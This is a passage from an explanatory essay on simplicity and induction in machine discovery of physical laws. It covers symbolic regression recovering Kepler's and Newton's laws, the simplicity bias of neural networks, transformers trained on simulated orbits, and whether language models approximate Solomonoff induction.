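A better reply is to limit the kind of data considered. If two predictors each include every program that runs within some time limit, both will learn any sequence that such a program can produce, and their forecasts of it will converge. Planetary positions take little computation, so they may well qualify. But this reply no longer covers every computable source. It assumes that the data can be computed within the time limit, and the early forecasts still depend on the machine.

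Sterkenburg accepts Neth's point and adds that any computable prediction method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's for some choice of universal machine and limit on its computing steps. Ebtekar and colleagues cite Neth among the critics. Their vantage point addresses the choice of machine but does not remove the dilemma, because their ideal predictor is also uncomputable.

### The bias of random neural networks

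If we cannot select a language on theoretical grounds, perhaps successful learning systems share one. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) reports an experiment with small neural networks that take seven binary inputs and return one bit. Seven inputs have 128 combinations, so a string of 128 output bits fully describes the function a network computes. When the experimenters set the networks' parameters at random, the most frequent functions all had low Lempel–Ziv complexity, a measure based on a common compression method that shortens a string by referring back to earlier patterns.

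Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested whether this bias explains why networks do well on new examples. They drew 100 million random settings of a ten-layer network and found that a function's probability fell roughly as 2^(−K), where K is its Lempel–Ziv complexity. The number of functions with complexity K grows as about 2^K, so the two trends cancel, and a random network is about as likely to compute a simple function as a complex one. If every function were equally likely, a random network would almost always compute a complex one.

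Mingard and colleagues also weakened the bias by increasing the spread of the random parameters from 1 to 8. The simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but this did not offset the much larger number of complex ones. They trained networks with the stronger and the weaker bias on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. The networks with the weaker bias did much worse on simple target functions, and both kinds did poorly on very complex ones. Networks trained on images of handwritten digits and everyday objects also did worse as the spread increased.

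This is better evidence than the earlier correlation because it involves changing the strength of the bias. Mingard and colleagues suggest that there may be fruitful links to Solomonoff's theory, and that we can learn something about the structure of nature from the success of neural networks in science.

Sterkenburg objects to the link with Solomonoff. The networks have one particular bias, which resembles one kind of compression, and he sees little meaning in treating it as a stand-in for a universal preference for simplicity. Every computable predictor corresponds to some measure of description length, so each favours what is simple by its own measure. Mingard and colleagues report similar results with other complexity measures, so the finding does not depend on the details of Lempel–Ziv. But those measures are computable too, and they can be far from Kolmogorov complexity. For example,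 a Lempel–Ziv compressor can barely shorten the digits of π, although a short program can generate them.

Sterkenburg thinks the useful question is which kinds of data suit the networks' bias. The experiment with seven inputs partly answers it, since the bias helped with simple targets but helped little with complex ones.

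## Programs that recover orbital laws from measurements

In symbolic regression, someone has to give the program a language of variables and operations before the search starts, and that language determines which formulas are short. Programs have recovered Kepler's laws and Newton's law of gravitation in this way, with varying amounts of help.

### How the search works

In ordinary regression, a person chooses the form of an equation, such as a straight line, and the computer adjusts the numbers in it. Symbolic regression searches for the form as well. Most programs store a formula as an expression tree, in which each operation is a node with its inputs branching off below it. For Kepler's T = a^(3/2), the top node is "power", with a and "divide" below it, and 3 and 2 below "divide". These five nodes are the five symbols counted earlier in the formula's description length.

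The program builds trees from the permitted symbols, adjusts the constants in each tree to fit the data, and scores the result for accuracy and length. The number of trees grows exponentially with their size. In *Globally Optimal Symbolic Regression*, Austel, Dash and colleagues (2017) count about 20 million trees that have up to three levels below the top node and use only four operations, three variables and constants.

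Many programs search for formulas by imitating natural selection. As Desmond explains, a genetic algorithm starts with a random population of formulas and discards the least accurate. It makes new ones by altering part of a surviving formula or by swapping parts between two survivors. It isn't guaranteed to find the right formula, but faster evaluation improves the odds. The program in *Discovering physical laws with parallel combinatorial tree search* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) can compare hundreds of millions of formulas within seconds, partly because it calculates shared pieces only once, such as x₁ + x₂ in sin(x₁ + x₂) and exp(x₁ + x₂).

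Most programs, including PySR, list the most accurate formula they found at each length. This list is called the Pareto front. Choosing one formula from it requires another rule, such as limiting the error or minimizing the total description length.

### BACON and Kepler's third law

Pat Langley and colleagues began developing the program BACON in the late 1970s. *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3* (Langley, 1979) lists Kepler's third law among the program's results, along with Ohm's law and the ideal gas law. *Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery* (Langley and Zytkow, 1988) gives BACON's rules for finding a relation between two quantities. If both rise together, the program calculates their ratio. If one rises while the other falls, it calculates their product. If a quantity is nearly constant, the program proposes that it is always constant.

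The first version of BACON worked on three invented planets:

| Distance D | Period P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 9 | 27 | 0.33 | 3 | 1 |

Orbital distance D and period P rise together, so the program computes D/P. This ratio falls as D rises, so the program multiplies it by D to get D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so the program multiplies these two terms and gets D³/P², which is constant.

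Heeffer, in *Models of Scientific Discovery*, objects that P = (11/60)D² + (17/12)D − 3/5 fits the same three planets, and concludes that BACON's rules were set up to find Kepler's law. Heeffer calls this quadratic simpler, but it needs three fitted coefficients to reproduce three periods, so it doesn't compress the data. The objection to the rules is stronger, because a program that mostly multiplies and divides is biased toward laws made of powers, such as Kepler's third law.

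BACON.3 used the real distances D of six planets from the Sun and their angles around it. It reduced the angles to a speed s for each planet, in degrees per day, and found that D³s² was constant. But nobody in Kepler's time could measure an angle from the Sun. *Prediction and Inference* (2024) points out that Kepler also had to guess that distance and period were the right variables.

Some ordinary people can find Kepler's third law once the variables are known. In *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* (1990), 14 people received the planets' distances and periods as unlabeled numbers. Four found the law, and a fifth came very close.

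### The ellipse in Kepler's own tables

Khoo and colleagues tried to recover the shape of Mars's orbit with AI Feynman, a program that uses a neural network to look for symmetries and other properties that let it split a problem into simpler ones. Their data were 180 positions from the Rudolphine tables, which Kepler published in 1627. Each position is a distance r from the Sun to Mars and an angle θ around the Sun, measured from the orbit's farthest point. In these variables, an ellipse of eccentricity e is r = p/(1 − e cos θ), where p is a constant.

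Given only r and θ, the program did not find an ellipse. Its most accurate formula was a cubic, 0.02θ³ − 0.09θ² − 0.01θ + 1.67. Khoo and colleagues then removed exponentials and logarithms from the permitted functions, because these make no sense for quantities with physical units, but this did not help. When they supplied sin θ and cos θ instead of θ, three of the nine formulas on the Pareto front had the form of an ellipse. One was r = 1/(0.6624 − 0.0613 cos θ), which gives an eccentricity of 0.0925, compared with the modern value of 0.0934.

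The program could already apply trigonometric functions, so supplying the cosine shortened the formula by only one symbol, or 3 to 4 bits. The ellipse therefore had a short description either way, but the search found it only when the cosine was supplied.

The most accurate formula on the front raises nearly the same expression to the power −1.0013 instead of −1. The change in the exponent has no physical meaning. It increases every distance by about 0.05%, which corrects a small error in the fitted constants.

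The tables already contain Kepler's ellipse, which he had published 18 years earlier, but Khoo and colleagues treat them as a compilation of Brahe's sightings that assumes only a flat orbit around the Sun. The rows are one degree apart in an auxiliary angle E, and an ellipse gives r = a(1 + e cos E), where a is half its long diameter. With a = 1.5235 and e = 0.0926, this formula matches the tabulated distances for 60, 61, 62, 91 and 92 degrees to within 0.003%. Brahe's error of two arcminutes corresponds to about 0.06% of the distance to Mars, so the tabulated distances are calculated values. AI Feynman recovered the formula Kepler had used to produce them, which is much easier than finding an ellipse in Brahe's observations.

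### Error limits and background theory

Austel and colleagues set a limit on the error and searched for the shortest formula within it. Their method can rule out large groups of formulas without trying each one, so a completed run proves that no shorter formula of the permitted kind meets the limit. They ran it on data about the planets of the Solar System and of several other stars. The program had to find a formula for a planet's distance d from its star, given the planet's period T, its mass m and the star's mass M.

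With a limit of 2%, all three data sets gave the correct formula, d = ∛(cMT²), where c is a constant. The planet's mass does not appear because it is negligible next to the star's. At 5%, the formula for one data set omitted the star's mass as well, and at 30% it became d = √T, which has the wrong power of T. The star's mass is easy to miss because d depends only on its cube root. If a star is 15% heavier, a planet with the same period is only 4.8% farther away.

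A program with too loose an error limit treats real structure as noise. The shortest formula can also be physically absurd. With a limit of 10%, another data set gave d = √(MT) + T, where M is a mass and T is a period, so the two added terms have different units.

*AI Descartes* (Cornelio, Dash and colleagues, 2021) used known physics to choose between candidate formulas. Symbolic regression proposed formulas for the orbital period in terms of the masses and the distance, and a theorem prover checked them against axioms for Newton's law of gravitation, the centre of mass, and the balance of forces on a circular orbit. Kepler's third law follows from these axioms.

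None of the proposed formulas followed exactly from the axioms, although some came close. For pairs of stars orbiting each other, the best candidate was

p = √( d³ / (0.9967m₁ + m₂) ),

in which the factor 0.9967 should be 1. Its largest error on the data was 0.53%. Another formula reduced this to 0.15%, but it had about 25 more symbols and included terms such as m₁³m₂². Cornelio and colleagues rejected it because it depended on the masses and the distance in the wrong way when they extended the range of the data.

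Description length would also favour the shorter formula here unless there were a lot of data. Judging by the overall errors, the longer formula saves about 1.3 bits per pair of stars, but its extra symbols take 75 to 100 bits, so it would need more than fifty pairs to give a shorter description overall.

The theory helped to choose a formula, but it already implied the law. The method is more informative when the theory is in doubt. Cornelio and colleagues also tested measurements of moving atomic clocks against two sets of axioms, only one of which assumed a constant speed of light. All the formulas fitted to the clock data conflicted with the set without this assumption, so the measurements counted against that theory.

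### From trajectories to a force law

Newton's law describes the force that produces the orbits in Kepler's laws. Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) searched for this force law in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*. They took the positions and velocities of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) from NASA's HORIZONS system, at half-hour intervals from 1980 to 2013. They trained on the first 30 years and checked the results on the rest.

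Lemos and colleagues used a graph network, a neural network that represents the bodies as points and their interactions as links. For each of the 465 pairs of bodies, it calculates a force from their relative position and an adjustable number for each body. They built in Newton's third law by making the forces on the two bodies equal and opposite, and his second law by dividing the total force on each body by its adjustable number, which therefore acts as its mass. Training adjusted the network and the masses together until the calculated accelerations matched the data.

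They then used PySR to find a formula for the force that the trained network calculates. PySR tried more than a hundred million formulas, and the one with the highest score was

F = −G M₁M₂ **r** / r³,

where **r** is the displacement between the bodies, r is its length, and G is a constant. This is Newton's law of gravitation. Each component of the force takes about 13 symbols, while the network has tens of thousands of weights. Yet the formula predicted the orbits more accurately than the network did.

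Fitting the masses again with the formula also reduced their average error, from 9.1% for the network's estimates to 1.6%. The errors were largest for bodies that have little effect on the others, such as Mercury and Venus, which have no moons. No choice of formula can fix this, because very different masses for such a body would produce nearly the same trajectories.

Lemos and colleagues acknowledge that the result depended on Newton's second and third laws and on spherical symmetry, which they encouraged by rotating the data at random during training. Spherical coordinates and logarithms of distance also made learning easier. HORIZONS calculates positions from a gravitational model that fits the observations, so, as with the Rudolphine tables, the search recovered a law that had helped to produce the data. But the task was harder than Khoo's, since the program had to infer both the force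 and the masses, which do not appear in the data.

Xia and Zhang (2026), in *Data-driven Progressive Discovery of Physical Laws*, reached the law of gravitation in steps instead of looking for it in a single search. They argue that one-step searches tend to produce long formulas without physical meaning. Their data covered the Solar System, exoplanets and pairs of stars, with the masses M and m, the distance R, the period T and the force F. For pairs of stars, the program found

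F = [mM/(M + m)] × 4π²R/T²

and

(M + m)T²/R³ = 4π²/G.

The second equation is the general form of Kepler's third law. Using it to replace 4π²/T² in the first gives F = GMm/R², the law of gravitation.

However, Xia and Zhang had calculated the force from the motion beforehand, using Newton's second law, rather than measuring it. For a circular orbit, that calculation is the first equation, so the program recovered a formula that they had already applied. They correctly note that the calculation does not assume the law of gravitation. The program recovered only Kepler's third law from the measurements, and the rest followed from Newton's mechanics.

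### Ranking every short formula

In all these studies, the search might have missed a better formula or the selection rule might have chosen badly. Desmond's exhaustive symbolic regression avoids the first problem by trying every formula up to a certain size. The limit is typically ten nodes (a straight line has five), and a search of that size takes about 200 processor-hours.

Desmond compared the exhaustive search with five other programs on 100,000 noise-free points from a bell curve, whose formula needs only seven nodes. The exhaustive search found the formula. Only one of the others found a bell curve, and in an unnecessarily complicated form.

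To rank the formulas, Desmond uses the description length, in natural units of 1.44 bits:

L = −ln P + k ln n + Σ ln cⱼ + Σ [ ln|θᵢ| + ½ ln Iᵢ − ½ ln 3 ].

P is the highest probability the formula can give the data, so the first term measures the fit. The formula has k nodes and n different symbols. The cⱼ are whole numbers that appear when the program simplifies the formula. Each fitted constant θᵢ has Fisher information Iᵢ, which determines how precisely the constant is worth stating. The terms in brackets are the length of the constant at that precision, including one bit for its sign.

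Desmond applied the method to the expansion of the universe. The data relate the expansion rate H to the redshift z, which measures how much the expansion has stretched light on its way to us and is higher for earlier times. In standard cosmology, the Friedmann equation gives

H² = H₀²(Ω_Λ + Ω_m(1 + z)³),

where H₀ is the present expansion rate and the other two constants are the shares of dark energy and matter.

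| Data | Shortest description | Advantage over the Friedmann equation | Formulas that beat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages of galaxies (32 points) | H² = θ(1 + z)² | 10.3 bits | 38 |
| 1,590 supernovae | H² = θ(1 + z)^(1+z) | 7.1 bits | 36 |

If we convert description lengths to probabilities, the top-ranked formulas are 1,240 and 136 times as probable as the Friedmann equation. Desmond still thinks it is premature to reject the equation. The top-ranked formulas are shorter and fit about as well over the limited range of the data.

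The supernova formula shows how this can happen. With H₀ = 1 and a matter share of one third, the Friedmann equation is H² = 1 + z + z² + z³/3. With θ = 1, the series for the shorter formula begins 1 + z + z² + z³/2. The expansion rates given by the two formulas differ by only about 1% at a redshift of 0.5, but by a factor of more than 5,000 at a redshift of 9. A small advantage in description length at low redshifts is therefore no reason to trust the shorter formula at high redshifts.

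Desmond also studied gravity in galaxies, where stars and gas accelerate more than the visible matter can explain. Most astronomers attribute the difference to dark matter. A rival theory, Modified Newtonian Dynamics (MOND), changes the laws of motion or gravity at very low accelerations, so that the actual acceleration there is proportional to the square root of the acceleration expected from visible matter.

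Many formulas gave a shorter description of the galaxy data than the usual MOND formulas. In most of the best ones, the actual acceleration approaches a constant as the expected one falls, which contradicts MOND. But when Desmond and colleagues generated artificial data from a MOND formula, the search again favoured formulas of this kind. The result from the real data therefore does not count against MOND, because the search would probably have produced it even if MOND were true.

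Testing the method on artificial data is a good precaution before treating the shortest description of a dataset as a law. If the method cannot recover a proposed law from data that the law generated, its failure to select that law from real data is only weak evidence against the law.

The choice of code for formulas matters most when there are too few data to outweigh it. Desmond searched for the energy function that drove the universe's rapid early expansion, using the only three useful measurements available. The formula with the shortest description was exp(−exp(exp(exp(φ)))), where φ is the strength of a hypothetical field. When the code instead gave shorter descriptions to combinations of symbols common in published theories, the best formulas were much more ordinary, such as θ₀(θ₁ + (log φ)²) with one set of operations.

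### A language model and disguised planets

Language models are trained on text that includes Kepler's laws, so a fair test has to hide what the data are. In *Can LLMs accelerate science?*, Panchekha simulated 30 years of observations from a planet like the Earth. The roughly 15,000 observations gave the directions of the Sun, a planet like Mars and a star near the celestial pole, rounded to a thousandth of a degree. Panchekha removed the labels and told ChatGPT Pro that the numbers came from three probes in a "nanocircuit" experiment and that the underlying model was extremely simple and almost geometrical.

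ChatGPT Pro worked for 67 minutes. It found that the signal from the disguised Mars repeated every 2.1 years. This is the time between successive alignments of the planet and the Earth with the Sun, though Panchekha takes it for the length of the planet's orbit. The real Mars takes 1.88 years to orbit the Sun, and Kepler compared observations that far apart, when Mars is back in the same place but the Earth is not. ChatGPT Pro then tried adding two circular motions together, which amounts to both planets moving in circles around the Sun. It did not reach ellipses, and its final report described a "rotating ray / breathing-orbit system".

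The data were precise enough to reveal the ellipse. Even Kepler's best circular model with correct distances left errors of about 0.12 degrees for Mars, or 120 times the rounding in Panchekha's data. Recording an error that large takes about 7 bits, so an ellipse would have shortened the description after a few observations. ChatGPT Pro failed to find the shorter description, just as AI Feynman failed without the cosine.

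Panchekha then told the model that the answer was two ellipses added together and seen through a spherical transformation. After another 41 minutes, it responded that the data supported this, but it could not reconstruct the transformation. Panchekha concedes that hiding that the measurements were spherical may have made the task too hard. This was also a single attempt by one model, so it is weak evidence about what newer models can do.

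### What people supplied

Panchekha's test is the only one here that began, as Kepler did, with directions seen from a moving planet. In the other orbital studies, people had already converted the data to more useful variables. The choice of variables is part of the hypothesis, but the length of the final formula does not include it.

| Study | Variables and coordinates | Operations and units | Physical principles | Result |
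|---|---|---|---|---|
| BACON.3 (Langley) | Distances from the Sun and angles around it | Ratios, products and straight lines | Planets orbit the Sun | Kepler's third law |
| Khoo and colleagues | Distance of Mars from the Sun; sine and cosine of its angle | Optional ban on exponentials and logarithms, based on units | Flat orbit around the Sun; ellipse already in the tables | Ellipse, but only with sine and cosine supplied |
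| Austel and colleagues | Periods and masses | Addition, multiplication, square and cube roots; Earth and Sun as units | None | Kepler's third law at a 2% error limit; wrong formulas at looser limits |
| Cornelio and colleagues | Masses, distances and periods | Arithmetic and square roots; consistent units where available | Newtonian gravity and balance of forces | Close approximations to Kepler's third law |
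| Lemos and colleagues | Relative positions and accelerations; spherical coordinates | Arithmetic; logarithms of distance; Sun's mass as unit | Newton's second and third laws; spherical symmetry | Law of gravitation and the masses |
| Xia and Zhang | Masses, distances, periods and calculated forces | Sun's mass, Earth's distance and year as units | Newton's second law | Kepler's third law, then the law of gravitation |
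| Desmond, cosmic expansion | Expansion rate and 1 + z | Arithmetic, reciprocals and powers | None in the search | 38 and 36 formulas ahead of the Friedmann equation |
| Panchekha | Times and directions seen from a moving planet | Model's own choice; angles in degrees, times in years | None; a hint that the answer was simple and almost geometrical | Circular orbits, no ellipse |

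## Accurate prediction of orbits without the law of gravity

A symbolic regression program returns a readable formula, but a neural network that only predicts a planet's next position does not, so finding out what it has learned takes further tests. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on orbits and tested whether it had learned Newton's law of gravity or, like Kepler, only how planets move.

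Their network was a transformer, the design behind current language models, with 109 million adjustable numbers. It learned from 10 million simulated solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. Each system was represented by a sequence of 1,000 positions in a plane, at intervals of a week or six months. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate, from −50 to 50 AU, into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own symbol, or token. Predicting a position was then like predicting the next word in a text. The training data came to 20 billion tokens.

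For systems outside the training data, the network's predicted positions had an R² above 0.9999. Planets move little between observations, so a high R² is not hard to reach. But one step ahead, the network's mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that each planet stays where it is, and 100 steps ahead it was about 1,000 times smaller.

### The inductive bias probe

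Many rules can fit the same few examples, so the way a network generalizes from those examples reveals its inductive bias. Vafa and colleagues used this to design a test called the inductive bias probe. The test starts with a proposed state, a set of quantities on which everything else is supposed to depend. In Newton's mechanics, the state of a planet and its star consists of their two masses and the planet's position and velocity relative to the star.

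The experimenter then invents a small dataset whose outputs depend only on the state, and fine-tunes a copy of the network on it, which means briefly training it further on the new task. The copy's answers for other inputs show how it extends the examples. No single answer is correct, so the experimenter repeats this with many datasets and looks for a pattern. If the network relies on the state, each copy should give the same answer for two inputs with the same state, and often different answers for inputs with different states.

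In one simple case, the inputs are lists of steps left and right along a row of five squares, and the state is the final square. Each dataset labels the squares 0 or 1 at random. A network that relies on the state gives the same label to any two lists that end on the same square.

For the orbits, Vafa and colleagues used 100 datasets of 100 examples each. They compared the network with an "oracle", a simple model that received the true state. The network gave similar answers for orbits with very different states, and different answers for orbits with very similar states.

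A network can score low on the probe and still have learned something about the state. Vafa and colleagues also tested networks on the board game Othello, where the state is the board. A transformer trained on 20 million games scored no higher than an untrained one at treating identical boards alike (0.70 against 0.71), and lower at telling different boards apart (0.62 against 0.84). But when both learned to judge which colour had more pieces, the pretrained transformer was right 96% of the time, and the one without pretraining 75%.

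### Five force laws from one network

Vafa and colleagues next fine-tuned the network to predict the force between planet and star. They trained it on 9,000 systems with one planet each, plus two known forces from each of 1,000 test systems. They then used PySR to look for a formula that gives the network's predictions from the two masses, m₁ and m₂, and the distance r. They ran this search five times, each time on a different random sample of 1,000 predictions.

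| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^(m₂))) |

The oracle predicted each force from the two training examples with the most similar true states. PySR recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples, so the samples contained enough information to find it.

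Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had a separate law for each sample. But all five formulas describe the predictions of one fine-tuned network. If those predictions follow no short formula, PySR may find a different poor approximation for each sample. Three of the formulas do not contain the distance, and their values vary by less than a factor of two, whereas distance alone changes the true force by a factor of almost 20,000 between the smallest and largest simulated orbits. The formulas are strong evidence that the predicted forces did not follow Newton's law, but weak evidence that the network had five separate laws.

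Three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also did poorly on a version of this task. For each of five systems, they received 450 positions and the force at ten of them, not labelled as a force. The masses are fixed within a system, so one known force and the inverse-square law would have been enough to calculate the other 449 forces. These models date from 2025, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

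### Objections to the force test

The network had a harder task than the oracle, which received the planets' masses directly. In a simulation where planets do not pull on each other, a heavy planet and a light one follow practically the same path, so their positions reveal almost nothing about their masses. Yet the force varies with mass, and the simulated masses varied by a factor of 10,000. The two known forces from each test system gave the network some of the missing information. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) makes a related point about networks that generate video: applying a law requires an initial state, so a wrong output may come from a wrong state instead of a missing law.

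Two further experiments by Vafa and colleagues mostly answer this objection. In one, they rescaled the forces on each planet of the Solar System so that its mass no longer mattered, and gave the network 1% of the forces as examples. The network still predicted the rest poorly. In the other, they trained a new network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses. Each body circles the common centre of mass, so the positions give the ratio of the masses, and the period then gives their sum. PySR's formula for that network's forces was m₁/e^r, which decreases with distance but is not Newton's law.

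In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that the fine-tuning destroys the knowledge it should reveal. They instead leave the network unchanged and estimate a physical quantity with a linear probe, a fixed weighted sum of the network's internal activations. In their replication of the orbital experiment, linear probes recovered the inverse-square force with a correlation above 0.90, compared with about 0.05 after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned network had discarded quantities that change along an orbit, such as speed and distance, and relied on constants such as mass. This fits the table above, where three of the five formulas contain a mass and no distance.

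Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. In a simulated supernova, a fine-tuned network estimated the energy fairly accurately even though the original network had not learned to predict the explosion.

However, a linear probe shows only that a network contains some information. Vafa and colleagues point out that several descriptions of the state may be readable from the same network, and that a probe cannot determine which one the network uses. Both findings can therefore be correct, because the network may have contained information about the force without relying on it when learning a new task from a few examples.

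### Seven thousand unrelated tokens

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure to the tokens. A transformer represents each token by a list of numbers, here 768, which start out random. At first, the numbers for two neighbouring bins are therefore no more alike than those for bins on opposite sides of the solar system, and the network has to learn from the data how all 7,000 bins are arranged.

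Liu and colleagues examined the network that Vafa's group had released. The weighted sum of each token's numbers that best matched its true coordinate had an R² of only 0.86. On the resulting map, a circular orbit broke up into four fuzzy clouds, one for each quarter of the circle. A network with such a map cannot reliably calculate the distances it needs to calculate gravity. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the network might store a better map in a form that a weighted sum misses. Its accurate predictions suggest that it recovered positions more precisely somewhere.

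In smaller experiments with sine waves, they measured how the quality of the map depends on the number of tokens V and the amount of training data D:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15.

By this formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. Using a list of more than about eight numbers for each token barely helped.

Using the coordinates themselves as inputs avoids the problem, but small errors then grow when the network predicts far ahead, because it has to use its own predictions as inputs. In Liu's tests the predicted planet often fell into the Sun or flew off to infinity. Adding random noise to the past positions during training taught the network to correct such errors. With the best noise level, continuous coordinates gave more accurate predictions than tokens for every amount of training data. Without noise, continuous coordinates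 could do worse than tokens when there was a lot of data, which may be why Vafa's group had found tokens better.

### Two past positions or a hundred

These changes improved the predictions, but the force still could not be read precisely from the network. Whether it could be read depended on the context length, the number of past positions the network can use.

Newton's law needs only two past positions, provided they are close together in time. If **r**(t) is the planet's position relative to the star and Δt is the time between observations, then

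**r**(t + Δt) ≈ 2**r**(t) − **r**(t − Δt) − (Δt)² GM **r**(t)/r³.

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last adds the star's pull. Liu and colleagues used units in which GM = 1 and a time step of 0.2. Suppose a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 has moved from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0). Moving on in a straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). The star's pull shifts that position by 0.04 towards the star, to (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places.

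Liu and colleagues trained networks with different context lengths and used linear probes to look for the force and for the size, shape and orientation of the ellipse.

| | 2 past positions | 100 past positions |
|---|---|---|
| R² for the force | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| R² for the ellipse | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| Long-range prediction | less accurate | more accurate |

The model that encoded the force precisely was therefore the worse predictor. Liu and colleagues explain that fitting an ellipse to many positions is less sensitive to noise than calculating the motion step by step. The simulation also favoured the longer context. The slowest planet took 89 steps to complete an orbit, so 100 positions always covered at least one full orbit, and every later orbit repeated it.

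Anyone who chose between these networks by their predictions would keep the one with the ellipse. To prefer the other, they would have to suspect already that a planet's motion depends only on its present position and velocity. The conference abstract of *From Kepler to Newton* says that its assumptions "do not need to know that much about the underlying law". They contain much less physics than the network with which Lemos and colleagues recovered the law of gravitation, but a limit of two positions is still a substantial hint.

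The high R² for the force also doesn't show that the network calculates the force as a separate step. Rearranging the formula above gives the force as a weighted sum of three successive positions, so a linear probe can read the components of the force from any network that predicts the next position accurately and still holds the last two. Because GM was the same in every simulation, the network could learn how one star attracts a planet, but not how the attraction depends on mass.

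The table also bears on the result of Internò and colleagues. An R² of 0.9 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.95, so the network with the ellipse would also pass a threshold of 0.90 for the force. A correlation at that level is not enough to determine which description a network uses.

### Why the data did not favour Newton

Vafa and colleagues left out the pull between planets. They generated each path by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's position on its ellipse at a given time, so their data came from a program that calculates ellipses. Liu's simulations calculated forces step by step, but for a single planet this produces the same ellipse. Ellipses described both sets of data completely, so a network that learned them had learned all the structure in its training data.

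Including the pull between planets might not have been enough. Each of Vafa's bins is 0.014 AU wide, or about 310 arcseconds at Saturn's distance as seen from the Sun. The best ellipse misses Saturn by about two bins and the inner planets by far less than one. With positions this coarse, even a perfect simulation of the Solar System would have contained little evidence for Newton's law over Kepler's.

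Liu argues in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?* that a network can have a valid model of the world without Newton's laws, just as people can predict the path of a ball without knowing physics. To get the network to learn Newton's laws, he suggests training it on more varied tasks, including chaotic motion, which can't be predicted by continuing a fixed curve. He and his colleagues are harsher in their paper, where they describe fitting ellipses as curve-fitting that falls short of scientific understanding. His own commentary fits the experiment better, because the data contained no evidence that the network's ellipses were incomplete.

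The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* uses Vafa's experiment as a warning about "prediction without compression". But accurate forecasts do compress the data, because they allow it to be encoded briefly. The network lacks a short hypothesis, and prediction error does not measure the length of a hypothesis.

A plain list of the training data takes about 255 billion bits, at log₂ 7,000, or 12.8, bits per token. Storing the network's 109 million parameters at 16 bits each takes about 1.7 billion bits, so even with those bits included, the network could give a much shorter description of the data than the list.

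A program that calculates ellipses might take a few thousand bits. It also needs the star's mass and four numbers for each planet, or about 460 bits for an average system at 20 bits per number. That comes to roughly 5 billion bits for all 10 million systems. Data encoded with the network must include the same information about each system, mostly in the first few positions, which the network cannot predict well. So the main difference is the 1.7 billion bits for the network itself, plus any extra bits needed to correct its forecasts.

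A prequential code would avoid writing down the network. Neither Vafa's group nor Liu's measured a total description length by either method. The total would probably have been shorter for a formula than for a network, but it would not have given a reason to prefer Newton's law to Kepler's. Both laws need the same numbers for each planet in these simulations, and their programs differ in length by a small, fixed number of bits that depends on the programming language.

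### Does good prediction show Solomonoff-style induction?

Some researchers take the success of language models as evidence that the models approximate Solomonoff's method. Wan and Mei, for example, argue that training a model to predict the next token approximates it. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, reply that such training rewards a model only for matching the probabilities in its training data, and does not require the model to consider programs or weight them by length. A network might still learn to do so, but predictive success is "compatible with, but not diagnostic of," this kind of induction.

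Wan and Mei turn a trained language model into a family of programs that print the data. The contribution of these programs to the universal prior M grows as the model improves. Zenil and colleagues accept this but point out that the contribution is only a lower bound on M. It can rise and still be far below M, because M also includes all the other programs that print the data. Wan and Mei's later version explicitly states the missing assumption that the contribution is close to M.

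The regret bound for Solomonoff's predictor supports Zenil's argument. The proof of the bound does not rely on program length, so we cannot conclude from a model's good predictions that its weights rely on program length.

Zenil and colleagues also tested their argument with 48 sequences of bits, each produced by a simple rule from a list of 11,250. Each method received 16 bits of a sequence and predicted the next 64. One of the methods, context-tree weighting, is a standard way to compress data by predicting each bit from the few before it.

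| Method | Bits predicted correctly | Loss per bit | Rules recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | 54% | 6.89 | 0% |
| Context-tree weighting | 54% | 0.81 | 2% |
| Listed rules, equal weights | 75% | 0.70 | 17% |
| Listed rules, weighted by program length | 65% | 1.81 | 10% |
| Listed rules, weighted by the complexity measure pyCDM | 72% | 3.19 | 38% |

Zenil and colleagues emphasize that context-tree weighting had a much lower loss than the transformer but predicted no better and recovered almost no rules. This is weak evidence, because neither method compressed the data well. Assigning every bit a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit, or 0.69 nats, per bit of data. The transformer, which had only 16 bits to learn from, had a far higher loss, and context-tree weighting had at best a slightly lower one.

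The last row supports their argument better. The pyCDM weights recovered more than twice as many rules as equal weights, although their loss was over four times as high, so the best method for prediction was not the best for identification. But the three methods in the lower rows had the true rule on their list from the start, an advantage the transformer and context-tree weighting lacked.

Equal weights also beat weights based on program length on all three measures. A likely reason is that the experimenters took 12 sequences from each of four families of rules, instead of choosing rules with short programs more often.

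In a second experiment, Zenil and colleagues tested 26 language models with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters on predicting sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2. They compared the models with a simple code that learns only how often each digit occurs. By the regret bound, a weighted average that gives this code a weight of 0.1 needs at most log₂ 10, or 3.32, bits more than the code. After 24 digits, every model exceeded this limit on its worst sequence, needing between 4.5 and 128 bits more than the code.

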